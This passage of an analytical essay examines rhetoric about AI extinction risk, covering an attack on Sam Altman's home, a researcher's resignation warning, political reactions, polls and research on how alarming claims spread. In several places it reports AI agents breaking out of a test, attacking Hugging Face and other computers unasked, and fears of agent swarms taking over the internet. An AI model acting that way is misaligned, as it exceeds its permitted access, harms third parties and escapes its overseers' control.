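The writer Andy Masley also called for caution when describing particular people, and drew a parallel with how people talk about abortion. The parallel is good because the beliefs have the same structure. Many opponents of abortion sincerely think that it kills children on a vast scale, and some compare it to the Holocaust. Almost none of them attack anyone, and the main anti-abortion organisations condemned Tiller's murder. But before the murder, a well-known television host had repeatedly called him "Tiller the baby killer". Nobody has shown that the nickname caused the murder, but the host could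 have argued against abortion just as forcefully without accusing one man by name.

One objection to softer words is that they understate the danger. Soares and Miller had both argued that listeners doubt a timid warning, and someone who thinks a company may kill eight billion people but calls this "concerning" invites that doubt.

Mowshowitz's own essay suggests an answer to the objection. He writes that all humans will probably die, but he avoids labels for people. "This company is taking a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone" frightens people more than "murderer" does, and it can be checked. It is also a charge of recklessness rather than intent, so critics have a better chance of supporting it. A speaker who follows the advice therefore loses less than the objection implies.

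A different weakness of the advice is that it might not have made any difference in this case. In the passages that Villalobos quotes, the suspect writes about "our impending extinction" and doesn't call anyone a murderer. If other people's words did influence him, they may have been the warnings of extinction rather than the insults. People who believe those warnings can't honestly withdraw them, but they can repeat that violence is wrong whenever they give them, as most already do, and they can avoid naming individuals when naming a company or a policy would serve as well.

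### What research can establish about causation

In experiments published in 2014, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe showed Americans political messages with or without mild metaphors of fighting. The metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. Because Kalmoe assigned the versions at random, the metaphors must have caused the increase. But he measured what people said about violence, and very few people who express support for it ever commit any.

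Studies of real violence need a different method. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott studied RTLM, a Rwandan radio station that urged listeners to attack Tutsis during the 1994 genocide. Hills blocked the signal in some villages, so he could compare them with similar villages that had good reception. He attributed about 10 per cent of the violence to the broadcasts. This is strong evidence that speech can contribute to killing, but RTLM openly encouraged murder while the state was organising it. PauseAI and Yudkowsky openly discourage violence, so the estimate doesn't apply to them.

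Even the Rwandan study measures an effect on a population and does not identify which killers would have stayed at home without the radio. A single attack has no comparison group. Abrams writes that Moreno-Gama's belief in extinction "later led him to attack" Altman, but she cites no study and doesn't mention his illness. His own document makes it likely that the belief was part of his reason, but that doesn't mean the belief was enough, or that he got it from the people commentators blamed.

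Abrams herself cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans, roughly 100 million people, said they were living in the end times. Almost all of them are peaceful, so the link between belief and violence must usually be weak. Such a common belief can't explain a very rare act without some further cause, such as psychosis, isolation or admiration for an earlier killer. Illness doesn't rule out the influence of words, since people in psychosis often build their delusions from ideas around them. The fear of extinction isn't itself a symptom of illness, because many AI researchers share it.

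The public's reaction suggests another influence. Mowshowitz was most frightened by Instagram commenters who cheered the attack, encouraged more, and seemed to have no interest in extinction. They reminded him of people who had celebrated the UnitedHealthcare killing. He adds that, according to polls, large parts of the public no longer firmly oppose political violence. Those polls may overstate support for it. Sean Westwood and colleagues found in 2022 that careless answers and vague questions had inflated American support for partisan violence to a median of 18.5 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent on their own measures. But even the lower figure represents several million people, which could be enough support for an attacker who hopes for approval.

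Four days before the attack on Altman, someone fired 13 shots at the door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who was asleep inside with his eight-year-old son. The attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson had supported a $500 million data centre, which residents opposed because of its water and power use and possible pollution. Exame reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts both attacks as terrorism, which it defines as requiring an intent to kill and to frighten or coerce a wider public for political ends. The think tank found no link between the attacks and no coordinated campaign. Nobody had been arrested for the shooting by October, so its motive is uncertain, but the note mentions only data centres, not extinction. If anger about water and power use can lead to a shooting, commentators can't assume that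 talk of extinction is the main reason opposition to AI becomes dangerous.

A trial could narrow the possibilities in Moreno-Gama's case. His messages might show that he was already thinking about killing when he joined PauseAI's server, or that the idea came to him later and from somewhere else. Doctors could testify about when he became ill. The court will need to decide what he did and intended, and perhaps whether he was sane, but it has no reason to decide whether he would have stayed in Texas if other people had used different language.

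## The extinction warning of September 2026 and its reception

Five months after the attack on Altman's home, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone, and his warning reached far more people than any earlier warning of its kind. The lines that people repeated mention no Nazis, terrorists or other historical killers. The episode therefore shows how a claim about mass death is received in politics when the speaker relies on his own standing instead of an atrocity comparison.

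### From one resignation to a call for a slowdown

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model is trained on vast quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* prints much of what he wrote. He said that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He thought many people at OpenAI had not understood the stakes. People at Anthropic had, but they believed they must get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

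Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that current models are not an extinction threat. Coxon told CNN the same, and said that today's models could at worst hack into something and damage infrastructure. Two widely read accounts, The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, leave out these caveats, so readers could easily think Hubinger and Coxon feared today's chatbots.

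Other researchers backed them. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that a 10 per cent risk was a "not unreasonable" estimate. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards, wrote that people could lose control of AI very soon and that most people could die. Bloomberg reported that Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by 10 September.

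On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". His post announcing it, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), described a three-part plan and committed Anthropic to the first part, which was to give outside evaluators the same access to its systems as employees have. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* quotes him as saying that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. Altman agreed and promised similar access at OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details needed work.

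In October Anthropic gave six staff members of the evaluation group METR the access Amodei had promised, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors.

### Trusting the people who build it

Many people accepted the warning because of who gave it. Senator Bernie Sanders stressed that AI's own builders admit the danger, according to the Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Hopkins (2026) wrote in a newsletter, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, that Hubinger's endorsement mattered more than the resignation.

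Coxon had made two claims. The first was that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone. Insiders are the best witnesses to what they believe, and Hubinger and Marks confirmed this claim. The second was that the belief is correct, and insiders have less authority on that. They know how companies train models and how little anyone understands the result, but nobody has any experience of a superintelligence. People who already feared one may also have been more likely to take a safety job at Anthropic, so agreement among its researchers is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people chosen at random.

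Experts outside the company also disagreed. Gary Marcus, who regards cyberattacks and disinformation as serious risks, said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans. The Cypriot newspaper Politis reported that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said science did not support the predictions. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that would have to slow down, which is a reason for caution about Huang's judgement. Anthropic's interests are likewise a reason for caution about Hubinger's.

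In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball objects to the deference itself. He finds it odd that a junior researcher started the panic and is dismayed that so few journalists asked where the two men's claims came from. He thinks the industry has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand, and that politicians and journalists have few ways to question it. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

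Ball is right that a job at Anthropic is not an argument. But Hubinger works on alignment, so he knows more than most people about one part of the question. The danger could also be real even though the myth of dangerous genius flatters the industry.

### The charge that warnings are marketing

Critics who question the speakers' motives disagree about what the speakers stand to gain. David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on AI, suspects a political motive. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, meaning that it wanted the government to adopt rules that would hurt its rivals more than itself. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a "psyop", a coordinated campaign of manipulation, tied to the coming elections and to competition from open-source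 AI. Sacks has also spoken of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials.

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, suspects that the warnings are salesmanship. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he argues that investors who have spent so much on AI need to believe it is the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. If AI can do that, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". He accepts that the risks may also be real, and says the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

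Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, and his finances are consistent with that. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that staff must stay six months before they own any stock, and that he left after four. This doesn't rule out a marketing motive on Anthropic's part. Hubinger still works there, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a price that could value it at $2 trillion. However, telling customers that the company doesn't know how to control its future products would be a strange way to advertise.

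The warnings also had costs. Share prices fell after Amodei's call, according to Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’*. Sacks wrote that Anthropic's share sale must wait until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026) reports that Altman ruled out selling OpenAI's shares in 2026 because, with so much happening on safety, it would be an "ill-advised moment". These facts are evidence against a deliberate campaign to raise the companies' value that autumn. They don't refute Serazio's theory, which doesn't require a campaign, but that theory gives no reason to think the risk is small.

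Trump asked why AI companies wanted rules that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If he is right about their effect, his own adviser's regulatory capture theory is wrong, because the companies can't be seeking the rules for commercial advantage.

### Parmy Olson's question

In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asks why people who think their technology might kill a lot of humans keep building it. She reports that Anthropic doesn't appear to have many more safety staff than its rivals, and that it had recently refused to let a British government agency test its latest model. Amodei has said he wants Anthropic to become "the preeminent company" so that it can pull the others along, but Olson complains that he doesn't explain how racing harder makes anyone safer. She concludes that under Anthropic's logic, perhaps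 nothing could make it stop.

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that recent months had convinced him that more prudence was necessary, so he can evidently change his mind about speed. But a promise to slow down doesn't include a condition for stopping, like the one Rotblat had when he worked on the bomb.

Like Newport's dilemma, this complaint is about the company's sincerity, not whether the warning is true. Olson doubts extinction for separate reasons. She cites Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit and expects bottlenecks that will take years to solve. She also thinks it makes more sense to worry about hacking, privacy and people's ability to think for themselves, because the probability of extinction and the path to it are so uncertain.

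### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

In early October Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued about the claim itself. Alexander had challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined, saying such debates are confrontational, and set out four arguments in an open letter. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable and joked about a duel, but he also quoted Pinker's arguments and set about answering them in order.

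Pinker first argues that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that increases from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander replies that his argument needs only the ordinary sense of intelligence, in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He argues that models will eventually surpass humans unless progress stops first, and he sees no good reason to expect it to stop just below our level. He adds that mental abilities tend to go together in people, in other animals and in AI, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets. In 2022, Marcus had noticed that models failed at questions such as how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two others. Alexander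 points out that Pinker doubted larger models would overcome such failures, but GPT-4 did.

Alexander has the stronger argument about ability. Pinker's remark about experiments holds up better, because even a brilliant machine would have to wait for cells to grow or a factory to be ready, and people might notice what it was doing in the meantime. Also, a machine that outsmarts us would not necessarily kill us. To conclude that it would, Alexander also needs the claim that its aims would differ from ours and that we couldn't correct them. Marcus's complaint that nobody has given a realistic scenario concerns this part of the argument.

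### The Pentagon, the president and Congress

On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" about unemployment and the end of humanity. He described Coxon's post as a collection of everyone's fears "in one well-written tweet", according to *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg story republished in Claims Journal. He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with the government could deal with the harms. His explanation of why people are afraid does not settle whether the fear is justified. Michael was also in a dispute with Anthropic. He had helped to lead talks over the safeguards it wanted on military uses of its AI. After the talks failed, the Pentagon declared the company a threat to its supply chain, and Anthropic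 sued.

Trump responded on 14 September with six posts on his network, Truth Social. He called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax and called opponents of the technology traitors. NDTV's *SICK Conspiracy* quotes posts in which he accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Speaking by phone to a technology conference the same day, he repeated the word "hoax" but, as CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* reports, then said that "we have to be a little bit careful". Two weeks later he held a press briefing outside the White House with AI executives, including Amodei.

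Reactions in Congress did not follow party lines. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, promoted the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would create oversight of advanced models. Members of both parties supported an AI Kill Switch Act. Sanders, who is on the left, planned a joint event with Steve Bannon, a former adviser and close ally of Trump.

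Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Reason* magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Casar has already named a narrower goal for the next Congress, a ban on AI that builds better AI. In an early December speech reported by *Newsweek*, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again demanded a ban.

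### How journalists handled comparisons

The main news reports on Coxon's warning, by the Associated Press, Bloomberg, Axios, Fortune and The Next Web, contain milder comparisons but none to atrocities. The atrocity comparisons came from commentators and competitors: Cal Newport's "digital holocaust", Liu Shengyu's remark about Hitler and the bomb, and *The Nation*'s claim that AI already helps to commit genocides.

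| Comparison | Who made it | How journalists treated it |
|---|---|---|
| The Russia investigation and the "Global Warming Scam" | Trump | Gulf News challenged the part about climate, and Basu explained the pattern |
| A plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor | Axios | Axios developed it into an example about Boeing |
| The Cold War | Hopkins | Hopkins suggested that AI might be easier to fix |
| The 2023 open letter asking for a pause | Serazio | Serazio used it to argue that the alarm was not new |
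| A "fanatically devoted collective" | Amodei, about OpenAI's agents | Zee News called his terms stark, while ETV Bharat quoted them without comment |
| Overpopulation on Mars | The computer scientist Andrew Ng | Olson repeated it with approval |

Trump's comparison depends on his enemies having invented all these threats to damage him. Gulf News, carrying an AFP report, noted that he had dismissed climate warnings despite the scientific evidence. But if climate scientists were right, comparing AI researchers to them makes the researchers more believable.

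Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe. The important similarity with AI is that a manufacturer knows of a grave danger, cannot remove it, and carries on. Nobody in the example wants to kill anyone, so it supports only a charge of recklessness. The comparison does give the AI estimate some precision it lacks. Engineers can estimate how often aircraft fail from millions of flights, whereas Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and Axios itself explains that inside a laboratory 10 per cent may simply express enormous uncertainty. The example also ignores that passengers can refuse to board an aircraft but people can't opt out of the risk from AI, which makes the AI case look better than it is.

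Amodei's phrase "fanatically devoted" deserved more scrutiny than it got. It would fit the members of Aum Shinrikyo, but he was describing programs that attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack. Fanaticism suggests a belief or a cause, and nothing in his description of the incident requires either. The programs may have pursued a task too single-mindedly, which is still a good reason to worry about them.

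### Why this warning spread when others had not

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four similar warnings before Coxon's, made since 2023 by people at AI companies or leaving them. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", his post drew 6.1 million views, about 4% of Coxon's total. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 with the warning that the world was in peril, which drew about a million views in two days.

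Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against AI in the meantime, largely because of data centres, and that people who already disliked the industry were receptive to the warning that it might kill them. Most people came to oppose data centres in February and March 2026. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. By September, 64 per cent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building data centres rapidly was a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about electricity prices.

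He also describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an *availability cascade*. People find a claim more plausible because they hear it repeatedly, then repeat it themselves, which makes it more plausible to others. A cascade can spread a true claim just as well as a false one, so the number of views isn't evidence of whether the claim is true. Lichtenberg writes of over 100 million accounts, but X's view count can include the same reader more than once, and someone who opens a post may think it is nonsense.

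The mood about data centres can't be the whole explanation, because few people noticed when Sharma resigned, just as opinion was turning. Two other things had changed by September. In July OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. The two disclosures came about a week apart. When Coxon posted, the head of alignment research at his own company publicly agreed with him and put a number on the risk.

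People who acted on the warning mostly gave these two reasons. Amodei said he called for a slowdown because of AI's growing ability to improve itself and the attack on Hugging Face. According to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026), he feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Trahan mentioned models escaping from their laboratories, as did Bilal Chughtai, a safety researcher who had left Google DeepMind in July and issued a similar warning a week after Coxon. Sanders relied instead on the standing of the people speaking.

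None of them cited a historical atrocity. Newport and Liu made their comparisons after Coxon's post was already famous, so those comparisons can't have caused the surge, although they may have kept the argument going. The most widely read claim of mass death in this debate spread without a comparison to the Holocaust, so it is hard to argue that people will ignore the danger unless someone mentions the Nazis. Such a comparison might still have helped the warning reach more people.

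### What the polls show

Many Americans were worried about extinction well before September. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported that 36 per cent of 1,110 adults surveyed in late 2024 were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. A later YouGov survey, also from before Coxon's warning, found that 41 per cent were concerned that AI or another technology would do so.

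After the warning, the research firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. Kommersant's *Politico* reports that 63 per cent saw a real risk of AI destroying humanity. Of all respondents, 26 per cent called the risk moderate, 20 per cent called it significant, and 17 per cent thought destruction almost certain, a far more pessimistic view than Hubinger's. The difference between this 63 per cent and the earlier survey's 36 per cent should not be credited to Coxon, because a person can see a moderate risk without being concerned about it, and the surveys were nearly two years apart.

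YouGov asked a more consistent question over time. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the figures are now 61 and 44 per cent. Concern has clearly risen among liberals, but over almost three years that also included the break-ins and the row about data centres. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports YouGov's poll of 18 to 21 September, in which 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Trump's posts may have widened the gap, but conservatives' worry about extinction had hardly changed since 2023, so there is little sign that the posts reduced it.

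Support for action depends heavily on how the question is worded. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down support for a pause by 2024 vote, at 58 per cent on the left and 44 per cent on the right. A few days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted to slow it down, yet most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. These two aims are hard to reconcile, and Amodei's similar position has the same difficulty.

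There is less evidence about trust. CBS News found that people tend not to think AI companies will manage the technology responsibly by themselves. But distrust was already widespread in March, when a professor commenting on a Quinnipiac University (2026) poll noted a lack of trust in AI throughout the results. Neither poll measured whether people found Coxon or Hubinger credible. Someone who believes Hubinger has reason to think that Anthropic's staff are honest and that its future products are dangerous, and a question about trusting AI companies cannot separate those two opinions.

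## Why comparisons to atrocities spread

Coxon's warning reached a very large audience without an atrocity comparison, but Liu Shengyu, Cal Newport and others used one. Psychologists, sociologists and legal scholars have proposed several reasons why such comparisons might appeal to people and spread. Most of their evidence concerns other subjects, such as toxic waste and gun control, so applying it to AI involves some guesswork.

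### A danger with no example of its own

People who don't know how likely an event is often judge by how easily they can think of an example. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who named this habit the *availability heuristic*, tested it in 1973 with lists of 39 names. Each list had 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people who heard the lists, 80 wrongly said that the sex with the famous names had more names.

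Recent events are easy to recall too. Sunstein (2002) points out in *Probability Neglect* that more people carry earthquake insurance just after an earthquake, and that the share falls as the memory fades. People on flood plains rarely buy insurance if there hasn't been a flood lately.

Extinction from AI has never happened, so people have no example of it to recall. If Tversky and Kahneman are right, they will tend to underrate the risk whatever its true size, so a speaker who takes it seriously has a reason to borrow an example from elsewhere. An atrocity supplies names, places and a death toll. *The Terminator* is closer to the AI risk in one way, because its killers are machines, but everyone knows it is fiction.

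It is less clear that comparing AI to an atrocity makes people more worried about AI. The Holocaust was a genocide committed by a state, so listeners who think about it may become more worried about governments but not about AI.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic found that the number of people a hazard kills is a poor guide to how much people fear it. He and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, and he summarised the results in *Science* in 1987. People felt *dread* towards hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly. They also distinguished familiar hazards from ones that seemed new, invisible or poorly understood. Dread was the factor most closely tied to how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted it regulated. In one study, American college students ranked nuclear power the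 riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

People would presumably rate superintelligence high on both dread and unfamiliarity even without a comparison to the Nazis. Such a comparison adds more when the technology seems dull, like cloud storage, or friendly, like a chatbot.

Slovic thought that people reasonably care about things that experts' death counts leave out, such as whether they chose to take the risk. Sunstein (2001) takes a harder line in *The Laws of Fear*, a review of Slovic's work, concluding that sensible policy follows statistical evidence rather than ordinary people's judgement. That advice is difficult to apply to extinction from AI, for which there are no statistics.

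### Neglect of probability

Sunstein's own contribution is the idea of *probability neglect*. When an outcome arouses strong emotion, people concentrate on how bad it would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is. His main evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were:

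| Outcome to avoid | 1 per cent chance | 99 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When a loss of money became 99 times as likely, people offered 18 times as much to avoid it. When a shock became 99 times as likely, they offered less than one and a half times as much. They were only imagining the shock, so real payments might differ. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) report a similar result for cancer in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*. When they described the disease vividly, the amount people would pay to remove arsenic from water did not vary, even though the risk varied tenfold.

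Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in 1,000 and another at one in ten. With eight billion people alive, the expected deaths are 8 million and 800 million. That hundredfold difference ought to affect how much people would give up to prevent extinction. But a listener picturing the death camps may support the same measures in both cases, and so never ask which expert is right.

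Sunstein sets out limits to this effect. People handle small probabilities badly even when they are calm. In one study, participants offered about the same insurance premium against a risk of one in 100,000 as against one in 10 million. People also make the opposite mistake and treat a small risk as no risk. When nobody can assign a probability, it may be sensible to plan for the worst case. This could well apply to AI, since even Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement.

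Sunstein also writes that a government that wants people to worry about a genuine danger should avoid statistics and draw attention to the worst case. Calming people down is harder, because studies have found that discussing a very unlikely risk makes people more concerned even when most of the discussion is reassuring. Critics who describe extinction at length to mock the idea may therefore help spread the fear.

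### How the Holocaust became the standard of evil

A speaker who needs an evil that listeners will recognise at once usually chooses the Nazis. In a 2002 essay, the sociologist Jeffrey Alexander describes how the Holocaust acquired this role. When American soldiers reached the camps in 1945, newspapers treated what the soldiers found as one more set of Nazi atrocities and said little about the Nazis singling out Jews for extermination. In the hopeful story told at the time, the Allies had beaten a terrible enemy and would now build a better world.

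Over the following decades a tragic version replaced it. The murder of the Jews became the central event, one that victory had not redeemed and that people might repeat. Audiences learned to identify with particular victims through Anne Frank's diary, the play and film based on it, and a 1978 American television series that drew close to 100 million viewers. The Holocaust became what Jeffrey Alexander calls a *bridging metaphor*, which people use to judge wrongs that have nothing to do with Germany. He also noticed that people use the Holocaust as a standard because they consider it unique, but each comparison makes it seem less so. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum and its critics argued over this dilemma in 2019.

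If people built this standard through books, films and schools, it should be weaker in places where these taught fewer people about the Holocaust. In an Anti-Defamation League survey of more than 100 countries and territories, published in 2025, a fifth of adults had never heard of the Holocaust, and fewer than half accepted the historical account of it. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, argues that availability helps to explain why nations fear different risks. By the same logic, the Nanjing massacre of 1937 might be a more effective comparison for a speaker in China, and the genocide of 1994 for a speaker in Rwanda.

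Liu's remark is only an apparent exception. Many Chinese readers approved of it, but he used Hitler as a conqueror who must not get the bomb, and they could follow that without knowing anything about the death camps. A comparison to Eichmann would need far more explanation.

### Moral words and sharing online

Atrocity comparisons are full of words such as "kill" and "evil", which express both moral judgement and emotion. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, tested whether such language spreads. They collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, then counted the words that were on both a list of moral words and a list of emotional words. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with 19 per cent more retweets for gun control, 17 per cent for same-sex marriage and 24 per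 cent for climate change, or about 20 per cent on average.

The effect compounds. If each word multiplies sharing by *r*, then *k* words multiply it by

*r*ᵏ

so three words at 20 per cent each would raise sharing by about 73 per cent. For gun control and climate change, the extra sharing came more from people on the author's own political side than from opponents. A comparison could therefore seem hugely popular to the people who already agree with it while persuading few others.

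Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, doubted that the method could support this conclusion. They applied it to six other collections of tweets and found the effect in only two, and in one of those it disappeared once they controlled for factors such as the author's number of followers. They then counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet and found that a higher count predicted more sharing in four of the six collections. Since these letters are not a plausible reason for sharing a tweet, a correlation in a huge set of tweets may mean very little.

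Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, replied with a larger test of 849,266 messages, whose method they had registered in advance. They found a 15 per cent increase in sharing per word. They also combined 27 studies from five laboratories, with 4.8 million observations. One version of their abstract gives the average increase as 12 per cent, another as 13. At 13 per cent, three words would raise sharing by about 44 per cent, which is well below the original estimate but still large.

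Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) used AI instead of word lists to measure moral language in nine collections of tweets. *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, their report on work in progress, found that moral language was associated with more sharing in seven of them. Some of the effects were very large. In the tweets about gun control, the AI's labels were associated with 3.7 times as many retweets, while a word list showed no effect. But the AI was only slightly more accurate than the word lists, matching human judgements 72 per cent of the time against their 68 to 70. Because methods of similar accuracy produced such different results, the evidence that an effect exists is stronger than the evidence for its size.

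Experiments can test whether moral and emotional language causes people to share messages, which correlations alone can't establish. In five experiments with 2,498 people, Brady and Van Bavel found that adding moral and emotional expressions to political messages made people more willing to share them. However, opponents thought people who shared such messages were less open-minded.

Blame may also affect how far a comparison spreads. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that moral and emotional language spread widely when a controversy was about individuals' conduct, but that the effect weakened or even reversed when it was about how institutions govern. If that holds elsewhere, a comparison of researchers to Eichmann should spread further than a comparison of superintelligence to the conquest of Mexico, which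 blames nobody alive. Geoffrey Miller made a similar argument on LessWrong, though he also expected people to act on the blame.

### Sharing is not the same as reading

News sites depend on clicks, and people click on stories for somewhat different reasons than they share them. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) used the records of Upworthy, a site famous for its catchy headlines. From 2013 to 2015, Upworthy ran trials that showed visitors different headlines for the same story. The archive has 22,743 trials, of which 12,448 were suitable for comparing headlines. Because Upworthy assigned the headlines at random, the trials are much better evidence of cause than a collection of tweets.

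Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent. The average click rate was 1.39 per cent, so one more negative word would add only about three clicks for every 10,000 times the site showed the headline. A publisher with millions of readers would still notice the difference.

Sad words raised clicks, angry words had no clear effect, and fearful and moral words lowered clicks. Robertson and colleagues suggest that people click in private but share in public, where they also want to show which side they are on. If so, an atrocity comparison may do more to get an article shared than to get it read.

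None of these studies tested a comparison to the Nazis. They counted individual words, which can appear in a plain warning as well as in a comparison. Coxon's statement that AI "could kill us all" includes "kill", which Burton and colleagues give as an example of a moral-emotional word.

### How a cascade builds

Word counts can't explain why a whole community sometimes takes up a claim within weeks. Availability cascades, which Lichtenberg used to help explain the reach of Coxon's warning, might. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how one builds, roughly in these steps:

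1. A striking event draws attention, and somebody publicly interprets it as a sign of danger.
2. People who know little about the subject assume that the speaker knows more, so they accept the interpretation and repeat it.
3. Other people have doubts but keep quiet or join in, because they want approval or fear criticism.
4. The claim becomes more common in public, so examples of it come to mind more easily, and it seems more plausible.
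5. That brings in more people, and the process repeats.

Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately try to start this process *availability entrepreneurs*. Their motives may be selfish, generous or both.

Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside 21,000 tons of buried chemical waste. In 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, read alarming reports in the local newspaper and began organising her neighbours. Some of them shouted "You're a murderer!" at the governor, who was in a close race for re-election. Gibbs and her associates decided to take a child's coffin and an adult's to the state capitol, which she later called "a way of keeping us in the news". People who questioned the evidence risked fierce criticism, as step 3 would predict. A study reporting chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents leaked to the press before peer review, and scientists later discredited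 it. By then the government had agreed to move hundreds of families, and in 1980 Congress passed a $1.6 billion programme to clean up waste sites.

Small differences between people can determine whether a cascade starts. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose work Kuran and Sunstein build on, showed this in 1978 with an example that also fits an online forum. Suppose each of 100 members is willing to call AI researchers evil once enough others have done so. The first member needs nobody else to have spoken, the second needs one person, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. The first member speaks, the second joins in, and eventually all 100 have made the accusation. But if the second member needs two people to go first instead of one, nobody follows the first. Because the two groups hold almost identical opinions, the number of accusations is a poor guide to what people think, and it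 is an even poorer guide to what the researchers have done.

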